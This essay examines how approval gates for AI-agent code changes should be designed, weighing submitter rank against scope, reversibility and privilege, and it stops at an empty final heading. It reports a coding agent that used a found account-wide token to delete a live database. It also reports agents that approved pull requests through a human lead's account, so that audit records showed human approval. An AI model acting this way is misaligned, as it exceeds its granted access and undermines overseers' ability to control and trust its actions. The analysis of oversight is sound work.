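# Should oversight of AI-made changes depend on who submits them or on what they change?

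## What an approval gate is and what it can depend on

An approval gate holds a change until a person or an automated check approves it. A change here means any proposed alteration to code, configuration, data or infrastructure, from fixing a typo on a help page to deleting a database. Software companies have relied on such gates for decades, mainly code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it is added to the shared code.

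AI coding agents have made it harder for reviewers at these gates to keep up. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and submit the result with little human help. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year. Agentic AI accounted for over 80% of that growth, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Reviewers' time is now scarce, so an organisation needs a rule for allocating it.

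Under a submitter-based rule, the approval a change needs depends on who submits it, for example on the submitter's job level or track record. Under the alternative, a change-based rule, the approval depends on properties of the change itself, such as how much it touches, whether anyone can undo it, and what access it uses.

### From prompt to live system

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to show delivery dates on the checkout page. The agent reads the repository (the shop's store of code), edits a few files and runs commands to test the result. While it works, it may stop to ask permission, for example before it runs a risky command or opens a file of passwords. Such actions can do harm that doesn't show in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who carefully reviewed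 most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact figure matters less than the gap between how carefully these developers review code and how carefully they approve actions.

The agent then submits its draft as a package, which the code-hosting site GitHub calls a pull request and Meta calls a diff, and automated tests run on it. For pull requests from Copilot, GitHub's own agent, some of these automated workflows don't run by default until a person clicks a button. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to inspect the change first, because the workflows can have access to secrets.

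The next step is review. According to DORA, a research programme on software delivery, regulations commonly require segregation of duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change so that nobody controls it from end to end. This rule is harder to apply when an AI writes the change, because the engineer who prompted it is not quite the author but not quite an outsider either. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count approval from the person who asked Copilot for the pull request, so another reviewer must approve it.

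The reviewer does not have to be human. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count toward the number of approvals required. The feature is off by default, and administrators choose which file paths it covers. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes an agent that reviews and merges most of the pull requests in a repository with over 400 a week. The average merge time there fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

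After approval, the change merges into the shared code, and a release delivers it to users. Careful teams release in steps. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual method, in which a small part of the live service, called the canary, runs the new version for a limited time while engineers compare it with the rest. A faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives causes an overall error rate of 20% if it gets all the traffic, but only 1% if it gets 5% of the traffic. If the canary does badly, engineers roll back the service to its earlier version. Undoing the merged change in the code is called a revert. A failure in the live system that affects users or operations is called a production incident.

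An approval gate can come before a risky command, before the tests, before the merge, or between release steps. A rule about signatures on pull requests governs only the merge, so it doesn't cover commands that an agent runs while drafting a change.

### Who submits, who approves, and what changes

An oversight rule determines whether a change needs review and who reviews it, and it can use different facts for each decision. It is therefore useful to distinguish the submitter's rank, the approver's rank, and the properties of the change, which debates about oversight often conflate.

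Under a rule like the one Amazon reportedly introduced, a junior engineer's AI-assisted change needs a senior's signature. The submitter's rank determines whether the extra signature is needed, and only a senior engineer can give it. Segregation of duties is a weaker requirement because the approver only has to be someone other than the submitter, and may well be a peer.

Other rules don't depend on rank. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a feature that lets an organisation require the data team's review of every change to a database script, and two approvals from the security team for any change to the files that control logging in. The files being changed determine both whether review is required and who must give it. GitHub's *About code owners* covers a related option, which requires approval from whoever owns the files in question, so a director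 may need a first-year engineer's approval to edit a file.

In practice, organisations mix these criteria. RADAR, Meta's system for automating review of low-risk diffs, accepts a human author's diff only if the author has an eligible role and belongs to an on-call rotation, the group of engineers who take turns responding when a service fails. Software engineering interns also need 60 days of employment. These conditions depend on the submitter, but RADAR also excludes open-source code and code that falls under US financial-reporting law, whoever the author is.

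The submitter may be a machine with its own track record. One of Meta's agents works from runbooks, each a pre-written prompt for one type of edit. A runbook must go 60 days without a production incident, and meet other conditions, before its diffs can land without human approval. Adams and colleagues point out that two runbooks may make identical edits but be treated differently because one has a history of reverts.

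### Scope, reversibility and privilege

Three properties of a change matter most for what follows.

Scope is how many files, systems or users a change can affect, which is different from how long the change is. One wrong line in the settings that direct web traffic can take a whole site offline, while a long diff that corrects the same comment in 300 files affects no user. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers at the software company Rootly stopped treating the size of a diff as the useful signal and switched to its "blast radius", the usual trade term for scope. They also keep that radius small at first by releasing a feature to their own team, then a handful of customers, then 10%, then everyone.

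Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply people can undo the effects of a change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever made the change must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. The changed state must not have been seen, received or acted on by any outside party. A message sent to customers fails the last condition, because deleting it does not make them forget what they read. Where exact restoration is impossible, compensation may still be possible, such as refunding a mistaken charge.

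Restoring a good backup can undo more than the change it was meant to reverse. In file-editing tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but deleted whatever a colleague had added since. A reversible change can also do serious harm. An outage may stop a business from trading for two days even if every record is later restored.

A change's privilege is the set of access rights it uses or grants. *Privilege*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as a right that permits access to something otherwise restricted. An access token, a string of characters that works like a key, can carry such rights. Railway, a cloud-hosting company, issues some tokens that give access to a single project and others that give access to everything in a customer's account. The same command carries more privilege with an account-wide token than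 with a single-project one, even if it touches only one project.

An incident at one of Railway's customers in April 2026 involved all three properties. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, a rental-management platform, after a coding agent deleted its live database. Abdelwahab gives the host's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that the agent was working on something unrelated when it found a token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the work required. The database held the live data of an entire business. The command took effect immediately with no undo option, although the same deletion through Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the decision.

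Railway recovered the data and then extended the 48-hour window to commands of this kind. Whether a change can be reversed therefore depends on the system around it as well as on the change itself, and an organisation can often make its changes easier to reverse. The incident involved no pull request, so a rule about who signs pull requests would not have applied.

### The intern's typo and the principal engineer's deletion

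Suppose an intern corrects a spelling mistake on a help page, and one of the company's most senior engineers deletes a live database that a newer one has supposedly replaced.

If the rule depends only on who submits a change, the intern's correction waits for a senior engineer, while the principal engineer's deletion goes ahead without anyone else's approval. If the rule depends only on what is being changed, the correction merges after an automated check, and the deletion waits for a second person, who might ask whether anything still reads from the old database.

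A rule based on who submits a change and a rule based on what it changes give different results only for low-risk changes by junior people and high-risk changes by senior ones. Under either rule, an intern needs approval to delete a database, and a principal engineer can correct a spelling mistake without it. The cases where the rules differ may be very common, since organisations tend to give interns the small jobs and senior engineers the dangerous ones.

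### When a review pays for itself

A short calculation shows what each rule is trying to capture. Let p be the chance that a change is harmful, and L the loss that remains after rollback has done what it can. Let d be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful changes that the reviewer stops, and c the cost of the review, delay included. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the organisation pays c and still suffers the harmful changes that slip past, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper course when

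**p × d × L > c**

As an invented example, suppose a review takes 15 minutes of staff time and catches 70% of harmful changes. The intern gets one correction in ten wrong, and each mistake takes 10 minutes to repair. Reviewing a correction therefore saves an average of 0.10 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.7 minutes, far less than the 15 minutes it takes. The principal engineer gets only one deletion in a hundred wrong, but each mistake takes 10,000 minutes to repair, so reviewing a deletion saves an average of 0.01 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 70 minutes. Only the engineer's change is worth reviewing, even though the engineer is ten times less likely to make a mistake.

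For the spelling correction, no value of p would change the answer. Even if the intern were certain to get it wrong, a review would take 15 minutes and save only 7. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the corresponding condition for data that software extracts from financial documents and finds the same cut-off. When review is expensive enough relative to the loss from an error, no level of doubt justifies it.

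In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. E. Deming argued that a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none, as Michel Baudin's blog (2017) recounts. Inspecting every part is worthwhile when the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. This is the test above with a perfect inspector.

A quick check at an approval gate can be worthwhile even when a full review is not. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment with AI reviewers in which one lookup took 3 minutes, a full check took 27 and an escaped error took up 600, so a full check saved time overall only when the error rate was above 4.5%. Almost every reviewer checked everything or nothing. Yet a single lookup caught 32% of the planted defects, so it would save time at error rates above about 1.6%. The catch rates come from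 only 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, but the same reasoning applies to approval gates.

The test also treats each change in isolation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for unreviewed errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. In its example, the harm from one action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, so under the simple test, no actions would be reviewed. With the added term, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

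Rank and the properties of the change mainly affect different terms in the formula. The submitter's experience mainly affects p, and the reviewer's ability mainly affects d. The properties of the change mainly affect L: a canary on 5% of traffic cuts the loss from a faulty release to roughly a twentieth, if engineers notice and roll back as quickly as they would after a full release, while an immediate deletion allows no such reduction. They also partly affect p, since a change across many systems can go wrong in more ways. Larger changes probably lower d too, since 55% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

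### The short case for each

An organisation knows the submitter's rank before anyone opens the change, so a gate based on rank doesn't require anyone to estimate risk in advance, and nobody can get past it by calling a dangerous change small. Experience may also matter more when an AI writes the code, because the submitter is then the first person who can notice that something plausible is wrong. Requiring a senior person to sign off also identifies who is responsible for the change. One reviewer in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests, now asks who will own a change after the merge, and does not consider a mostly AI-generated change ready for review if no human can explain or maintain it.

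The argument for change-based rules starts from L, which can differ by a factor of thousands between a help page and a customer database. Error rates probably differ far less between a novice and an expert, and deleting a database does the same damage whoever does it. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common pitfall of approval processes, because it leaves people unable to concentrate on the changes that need attention. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes few gates for a documentation edit and many more for a database migration or a change to payments. Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed already require additional human review for high-risk changes made with their agents, and 65% want an agent to check in before it alters critical, production or security-sensitive code.

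## Rules that depend on who submits the change

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. This is the most widely reported rule of its kind, but Amazon denies having it. The disagreement over that report, and an earlier dispute over an AI tool called Kiro, show what such a rule is meant to prevent and how little anyone outside the company can confirm.

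### Amazon's outages in March 2026

On 5 March, Amazon's retail site failed for about six hours, and shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) lists the failure among four severe incidents in one week. Amazon said a software deployment caused the failure.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, reviewed the outages at a weekly technology meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained emails and a briefing note for the meeting. Rogelberg (2026) relays in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The meeting would also introduce new safeguards, including the senior sign-off. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated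 code* adds that Amazon had always had ordinary code review, so the new part was an approval specific to AI output.

Amazon disputed most of this. The company told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers need no such sign-off, that only one incident discussed at the meeting was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. In the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the mistake spread further than it should have.

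Managers may have drafted the rule and then dropped it. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI from the internal document before the meeting. The deletion would fit a plan that was still changing, but it could equally be a correction. The episode provides no evidence on how well senior sign-off works, because it isn't clear that anyone at Amazon ever had to get it.

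The press also reported controls that depended on the system being changed. According to NDTV, which cites Business Insider, Treadwell wrote that temporary measures would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. The measures covered roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems that can directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the duration as 90 days and lists ordering and payments among the functions covered.

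This is a change-based rule. Amazon's denial concerned approvals for engineers who use AI tools, so it doesn't contradict these reports. The rule also fits Amazon's own diagnosis. If the problem was that one person's mistake had too wide an effect, extra care around systems with wide effects helps whoever makes the next one.

### The Kiro interruption of December 2025

The Financial Times had already linked an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, to AI. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make changes. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper, as quoted by The Decoder, that there had been at least two outages in which engineers let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The employee called the outages small but entirely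 foreseeable.

Amazon answered that the December event affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Amazon blames user error, a "misconfigured role", meaning that someone had set up access rights incorrectly. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

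The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened in December. An agent may well have made the damaging change, and may have been able to make it only because of the faulty access rights. Neither side mentions how senior the engineers were, so the case cannot show whether a rule based on rank would have helped. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. This requirement depends on the access involved, and the reviewer need not be more senior than the engineer.

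### Does the submitter's experience predict faults?

A senior sign-off rule makes sense only if less experienced people submit more faulty changes. Good evidence supports this link for code that people write themselves. In *Predicting Risk of Software Changes*, Mockus and Weiss (2000) modelled the chance that an update to telephone-switching software would cause a failure. They found that the developer's experience and the number of files and subsystems the change touched were both essential to the prediction. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei and colleagues (2013) built similar models for eleven open-source and commercial projects. On average, the models identified 64% of the changes that went on to cause defects. The models combined experience with the size, spread and purpose of the change and the history of the files, so this figure doesn't show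 how much experience contributes alone.

Both studies measured experience by counting the developer's earlier changes, sometimes giving more weight to recent ones or counting only those to the same subsystem. Neither measured job level. A principal engineer in the first week at a new company would score zero, well below a second-year engineer who looks after the payment code. Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, found that an author's experience with the particular file matters more than general experience. An organisation that wants to use experience should therefore count a person's earlier work on the code in question, which its records already contain, before considering their job title.

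Even an accurate measure of experience only matters for some changes. Take the earlier test, under which a review is worthwhile when p × d × L exceeds c, and suppose that juniors' changes are harmful more often than seniors'. Reviewing the junior's change but not the senior's is right only when

**c / (p_junior × d) < L < c / (p_senior × d)**

In an invented example, 4% of juniors' changes and 2% of seniors' changes are harmful, and a 15-minute review catches 70% of the harmful ones. A junior's change is then worth reviewing if the loss from a harmful change exceeds 15 / (0.04 × 0.7), or about 536 minutes. For a senior's change the threshold is about 1,071 minutes. The submitter's rank therefore affects the decision to review only when the loss would be between roughly 9 and 18 hours. Below that range neither change is worth reviewing, and above it both are.

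The ratio of the top of this range to the bottom equals the ratio of the junior's error rate to the senior's. If juniors err twice as often, the top is twice the bottom. Losses can differ by a factor of thousands, so a rule based on rank will be wrong for many changes even where rank predicts faults.

AI could narrow or widen the gap between the two error rates. If a novice and an expert give an agent the same task, they may submit much the same code, and the gap would nearly disappear. But an expert may describe the task better and notice when the result is wrong, while a novice can now submit changes that they could not have written and cannot judge. The studies above don't show which will happen, because they predate coding agents. Amazon's wiki incident suggests that the relevant experience is with the system being changed, since someone of any rank who had worked on that system would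 have been more likely to know that the page was out of date.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October 2026, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked what makes a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. About 82% gave great weight to a professional response to the first feedback, and 81% to evidence of testing. Only 23% gave great weight to an active GitHub profile. This evidence is indirect, because these are stated preferences and a GitHub profile is not a job level. Still, reviewers who see many AI-written changes appear to give more weight to a newcomer's conduct in the current review than to reputation. Status does matter to some, since a third would apply a stricter standard to a newcomer than to an established contributor if they suspected the newcomer of submitting AI output and moving on.

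### Which changes count as AI-assisted?

The reported Amazon rule also depends on someone identifying which changes are AI-assisted. In the wiki incident, Amazon says the AI tool gave advice but wrote no code. A rule limited to AI-written code would have missed that change, and a rule for AI-assisted changes would have caught it only if the engineer had mentioned the advice.

Many projects rely on the submitter to disclose AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises work by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. About half of those policies required disclosure. A junior engineer who knows that disclosing AI use means waiting for a senior engineer has a reason not to disclose it.

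Labels can be unreliable even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) audited twelve weeks of changes at Bashi AI, a London financial-technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. The accounts of the team's two other engineers opened 236 of the pull requests that merged, and 170 of these carried a marker of agent involvement. The engineers marked their AI-assisted work inconsistently, so nobody can assume that people wrote the other 66 unaided. When Manji asked both engineers to rate, out of 5, how well they knew whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request, they answered 2 and 3.

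The "AI-assisted" label will also distinguish fewer changes as AI use spreads. A memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), says AI will be at the center of software engineering practice and urges those who don't yet use it in their daily work to start as soon as possible. Once all of them use it, a rule about juniors' AI-assisted changes will apply to everything juniors submit.

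The label influences reviewers. Respondents to the October survey said how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the eight kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
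| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest gap between the columns is 33 percentage points, for restructuring, while the gap between cleanup and security-sensitive code is 78 points when a person wrote both. The kind of change therefore mattered more to these reviewers than who or what wrote it. The AI question always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation, so the survey treats the differences between the columns as upper limits on the effect of authorship. The answers measure willingness to accept a change, not how often such changes fail.

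### What a senior signature can provide

A rule based on rank is simple to apply and puts a named person behind each change. Junior engineers may also learn from it, because they get regular comments from someone more experienced.

The training benefit depends on how the junior uses the AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 195 reviewers gave substantive answers about how their communication differs for AI-written pull requests, and about 28% of them described becoming more direct or mentoring less. One had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unmodified AI output, but would still help newcomers who first showed that they understood the change. Of the 128 reviewers who discussed effort, 57% described putting more effort into a review when the submitter had visibly put effort into the work.

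A senior engineer who keeps receiving unexamined AI output is therefore likely to check it and move on, and the junior learns little. Having more to review makes this worse, and about 78% of the survey's respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. A manager who wants the rule to train people could require juniors to explain the change in their own words before a senior looks at it. Similarly, 56% of respondents would ask newcomers to show their understanding if they suspected them of submitting AI output without intending to stay involved.

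Many reviewers want a person to be responsible for AI-written code. Before reviewing an AI-written pull request in detail, 42% look for evidence that a known human will maintain the code, and 32% look for an explicit statement of ownership. More look for passing tests (67%) and a clear description (57%). Asked separately how their habits had changed, about 60% of the 200 who gave substantive answers said they asked about the reasons for a change, the use of AI or who would own the result.

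By "owner", these reviewers usually mean the submitter, who should understand the change, be able to explain it and fix it later. Ownership in this sense doesn't depend on seniority. A first-year engineer can meet these expectations, possibly better than a director who signs forty changes a day. Of the 171 respondents who proposed a team rule, 15% instead wanted to send AI-written changes to someone with the right authority for the risk involved, such as a domain owner for code that handles permissions or passwords.

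### When an account no longer shows who decided

A signature identifies a responsible person only if that person made the decision. For more than a quarter of recent changes at Bashi AI, nobody can now establish whether the signer made the decision.

Bashi AI builds software that analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, including how it authorises, tests and approves changes. As evidence, Bashi AI chose a rule that someone other than the author must approve every change to the main codebase.

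Manji checked all 263 merges into that codebase between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding routine bot updates. Every merge had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 (27%), a coding agent had submitted the only valid approval, using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by the lead.

All 71 pull requests came from engineers' accounts, and 57 carried markers of agent work. The records therefore showed 57 AI-assisted changes by engineers, all approved by the lead who manages them, which is very close to what the reported Amazon rule would have required. An auditor who checked only the approvals would have found full compliance but could not have told whether the lead had looked at any of the changes.

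Manji made some of the 71 decisions and had an agent pass them on, but left others to agents with instructions to review the change critically. Nobody recorded which decisions were Manji's, so the audit does not show how many were made without a human. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

Agents also submitted work through the lead's account. Over the twelve weeks, that account opened 487 of 723 pull requests, not counting the bot's, and nearly all of the 487 came from agents. Once the gate was in force, Bashi AI's rule still required another person's account to approve them. A rule that exempted senior submitters would have let these pull requests, two thirds of the non-bot total, skip that approval.

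The remaining 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers' accounts. Manji had no records of the agent sessions on their machines, so these approvals may not reflect unaided human review either. One engineer described using agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checking the findings and deciding whether to approve.

Manji proposes giving agents their own identities and letting only people approve changes. The record should also show whose decision each action carried out, and it should come through a channel the agent cannot use, so that the agent cannot write its own evidence. The gate has to count only people's approvals, since separate identities would not be enough if an agent's approval still counted. GitHub does not count approval from the person who asked Copilot for a pull request, but that rule does not solve this problem because it covers only GitHub's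 own agent.

Bashi AI had not yet tested these proposals. Three days after the study ended, the company's agents were still working through the lead's account, though Manji planned to separate them before the audit. The study covered one team of three for two weeks and was written by the person whose approvals are in question, so the 27% figure can't be applied to other companies. The same gap can arise wherever agents can approve changes through a person's account.

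Manji also recommends that a team define what a person's approval means. For the engineer who reviews with agents, it means having checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not having read every line. A company that requires senior sign-off would need to decide which kind of review it wants.

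## What experienced reviewers catch and miss

Requiring a senior engineer's signature assumes that senior engineers catch more harmful changes than the peers who would otherwise review them. This is an assumption about d, the reviewer's catch rate, in the test p × d × L > c.

"Senior" can mean a high job level, many years of programming, many past reviews, or familiarity with the code being reviewed. These often go together, but a principal engineer who is new to a team doesn't yet know its code. No study below compares the catch rates of reviewers at different job levels, so the evidence on job level is indirect and depends on how much the other kinds of experience help.

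### Experiments with known vulnerabilities

The most direct way to measure how many flaws reviewers catch is to give many reviewers the same faulty code. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. Nobody found all seven. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites the experiment as evidence that manual security review is not very effective. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. With 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from experience, though it would probably have shown a large one.

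Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of their apparent skill may therefore be a greater readiness to report problems. An organisation that wants to catch more vulnerabilities may also have to accept more work handling false alarms.

Braz and colleagues ran an experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. In one version, an attacker could slip database commands into an input, a textbook attack called SQL injection. In the other, an employee could buy a negative number of vacation days and receive money instead of paying. Participants detected the SQL injection vulnerability much more easily. The researchers then warned everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, and many who had missed it found it on a second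 look, but 60 participants still did not. How often participants reviewed code also affected whether they found it.

The warning suggests that some reviewers had the knowledge but weren't looking for security problems. A follow-up by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), *Less is More*, tested this with 150 participants. Those asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those given no special instructions. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the change, brought no significant further improvement. Asking a reviewer to look for security problems costs almost nothing, so an organisation should probably try it before paying for a more senior reviewer. The experiment did not compare the two directly.

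### Security defects at Chromium OS

Experiments like these use code that no participant has seen before, so they can't show how much knowing the code helps reviewers. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examines this using real reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

The researchers used a case-control design, which is common in medicine, where it means comparing the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. In this study, every change contained a security defect, which reviewers had pointed out in 516 reviews and missed in 374. The researchers found the 516 by searching 404,878 reviews for security-related words and checking the results by hand. They found the 374 by tracing 239 security bugs that developers later fixed back to the changes that had introduced them.

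This design suits rare events, because a random sample of reviews would contain few security defects. But 516 out of 890, or 58%, is not a catch rate, because the proportion depends on how the authors collected the two groups, and neither group includes defects that nobody has yet found.

The authors then modelled how each property of a review relates to the odds that reviewers caught the defect. Each additional directory (folder of code) multiplied the odds by 0.76, a figure called the odds ratio. If reviewers had an even chance of catching a defect in a change to one directory, they would have about a 43% chance in a change to two. The table shows six of the nine properties that made a significant difference.

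| Property of the review | Odds ratio for catching the defect |
|---|---|
| The change fixes a bug | 4.55 |
| Reviewer's share of the file's earlier reviews | 1.83 |
| Time from the start to the end of the review | 1.01 |
| Number of earlier reviews between this author and reviewer | 1.01 |
| Reviewer's total number of past reviews | 0.99 |
| Number of directories in the change | 0.76 |

The ratios have different units, so their sizes are not comparable. The 1.83 compares a reviewer who took part in all of a file's earlier reviews with one who took part in none. The 0.99 applies to each additional past review, so taken at face value, 100 more reviews would multiply the odds by 0.99^100, or about 0.37. But the model fits a curve to this variable, so the real effect is unlikely to be that regular.

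Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a defect, while those with more experience of the particular file were more likely to. The lower detection rate may also be linked to coding experience, because reviewers who had done many reviews had usually also written many changes, and the authors kept only the number of reviews in the model. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, which weakens the case for rules that simply require another reviewer's approval.

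The link with review time is harder to interpret. Review time here means the whole period until the change merged or its author abandoned it, not the time spent reading. A reviewer who finds a defect usually sends the change back to its author to fix, which lengthens the review. Long reviews may therefore be as much a result of catching defects as a cause of it.

The type of defect also mattered. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, but only 8 of 66 faults in access control and 9 of 81 failures to check input properly. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function from a line or two of code, but has to understand much more of the surrounding system to judge whether access control is right, which gives an obvious advantage to someone who works on that system.

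### Why frequent reviewers might miss more

Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers might do worse because they become tired and less cautious, or because they have less time for each review, since most projects treat reviewing as a secondary duty. Ordinary reviewing may also not teach the special skills needed to spot security defects.

Another possibility is that experienced reviewers get the harder changes. In an invented example, a senior reviewer catches 80% of defects in easy changes and 40% in hard ones, while a junior catches 70% and 30%. If four in five of the senior's changes are hard and four in five of the junior's are easy, the senior catches 48% overall and the junior 62%, even though the senior is better at both kinds. The Chromium OS model adjusts for the number of directories and the complexity of the file, which should remove some of this distortion, but it does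 not adjust for the type of defect. If experienced reviewers handle most of the changes to access control, they will appear worse at catching defects than they are.

The data can't distinguish between these explanations. If hard assignments explain the result, a senior sign-off rule may still raise the catch rate, but if workload explains it, the rule could lower the rate by sending more changes to fewer people. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, count a review as rushed if it goes faster than 200 lines an hour. Suppose one senior engineer signs off for five juniors who each submit two 150-line changes a day, a plausible volume with coding agents. At 200 lines an hour, the senior would spend seven and a half hours a day on review.

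### Evidence that experience helps

Other studies find more benefit from experience. Paul and colleagues cite *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), a study of review comments at Microsoft, for the point that experienced developers give more useful feedback. The share of a reviewer's comments that were useful to the code's author rose steeply during the reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. This suggests that reviewers improved by learning the company's code and habits more than by gaining general skill, which would probably take longer to level off. Useful comments can also concern confusing names or missing tests, so their share doesn't measure how many defects a reviewer catches.

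Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues reported in *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015) that the experience and workload of reviewers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, were each associated with whether the changes they reviewed later caused bugs. A senior sign-off rule gives each change a more experienced reviewer but also gives that reviewer more changes to review, so it could either reduce or increase the number of bugs.

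Relevant experience can also be narrow. In *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-Technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Tejeda and colleagues (2014) found that files in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, were less often vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in reviews that fixed earlier vulnerabilities. Files were more often vulnerable if the people working on them were unfamiliar with each other. The second result agrees with the Chromium OS finding on earlier reviews between the same two developers. Paul and colleagues think such pairs learn each other's weaknesses and know where to look.

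Krutauz and colleagues asked more broadly whether measures of code review explain the defects found after a release. They repeated an earlier study of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and extended it to Chrome. Their measures included how many changes to a component its main authors had neither written nor approved, and how much a typical reviewer had previously worked on the component. Models without any review measures explained defects at least as well as models with them. The apparent effect of review also varied between releases and depended on which variables the researchers kept in the model. The strongest and most stable predictors were earlier defects, the size of the component and who had written it.

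This doesn't show that review is useless, because Chrome requires a review of every change and the study had no unreviewed code for comparison. The study also counted defects by component, which can hide what happened in any single review. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a new rule about reviewers would sharply cut production incidents. If expert review had a large and direct effect on defects, it should have shown up at least partly in the models.

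### Large changes lower the catch rate

The evidence on size is more consistent than the evidence on experience. In the Chromium OS model, the number of directories a change touched had more explanatory power than any other variable. Changes that touched many directories also tended to touch many files and lines, so the number of directories stands for size in general. If reviewers had a 60% chance of catching a defect in a change to one directory, an odds ratio of 0.76 for each additional directory would give them about a 40% chance in a change to four.

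Much of the practical advice on this subject comes from a study of code reviews at Cisco, the network-equipment maker. CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever* describes how reviewers compared the old and new code side by side and logged each defect, with its severity and type, separately from ordinary comments. They logged fewer defects per line as changes grew. Defects per line is an imperfect measure of the share of defects they caught, since nobody knows how many the code contained, and long changes may include more routine code.

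In a blog post summarising a book on code review, MacIver (2016) says that reviews become less useful beyond about 200 lines, and that reviewers become much less effective as a review approaches an hour. MacIver suggests that these may be the same limit, because most people may be unable to read code properly any faster. If so, a more senior reviewer would not help much with a 2,000-line change, because they too would have only about an hour of good attention.

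Size therefore matters for a different reason than scope does, because a wide scope raises L and a long change lowers d. The natural remedy for a change that is too long to check is to ask the submitter to split it, which is easier to ask when an agent can do the splitting.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

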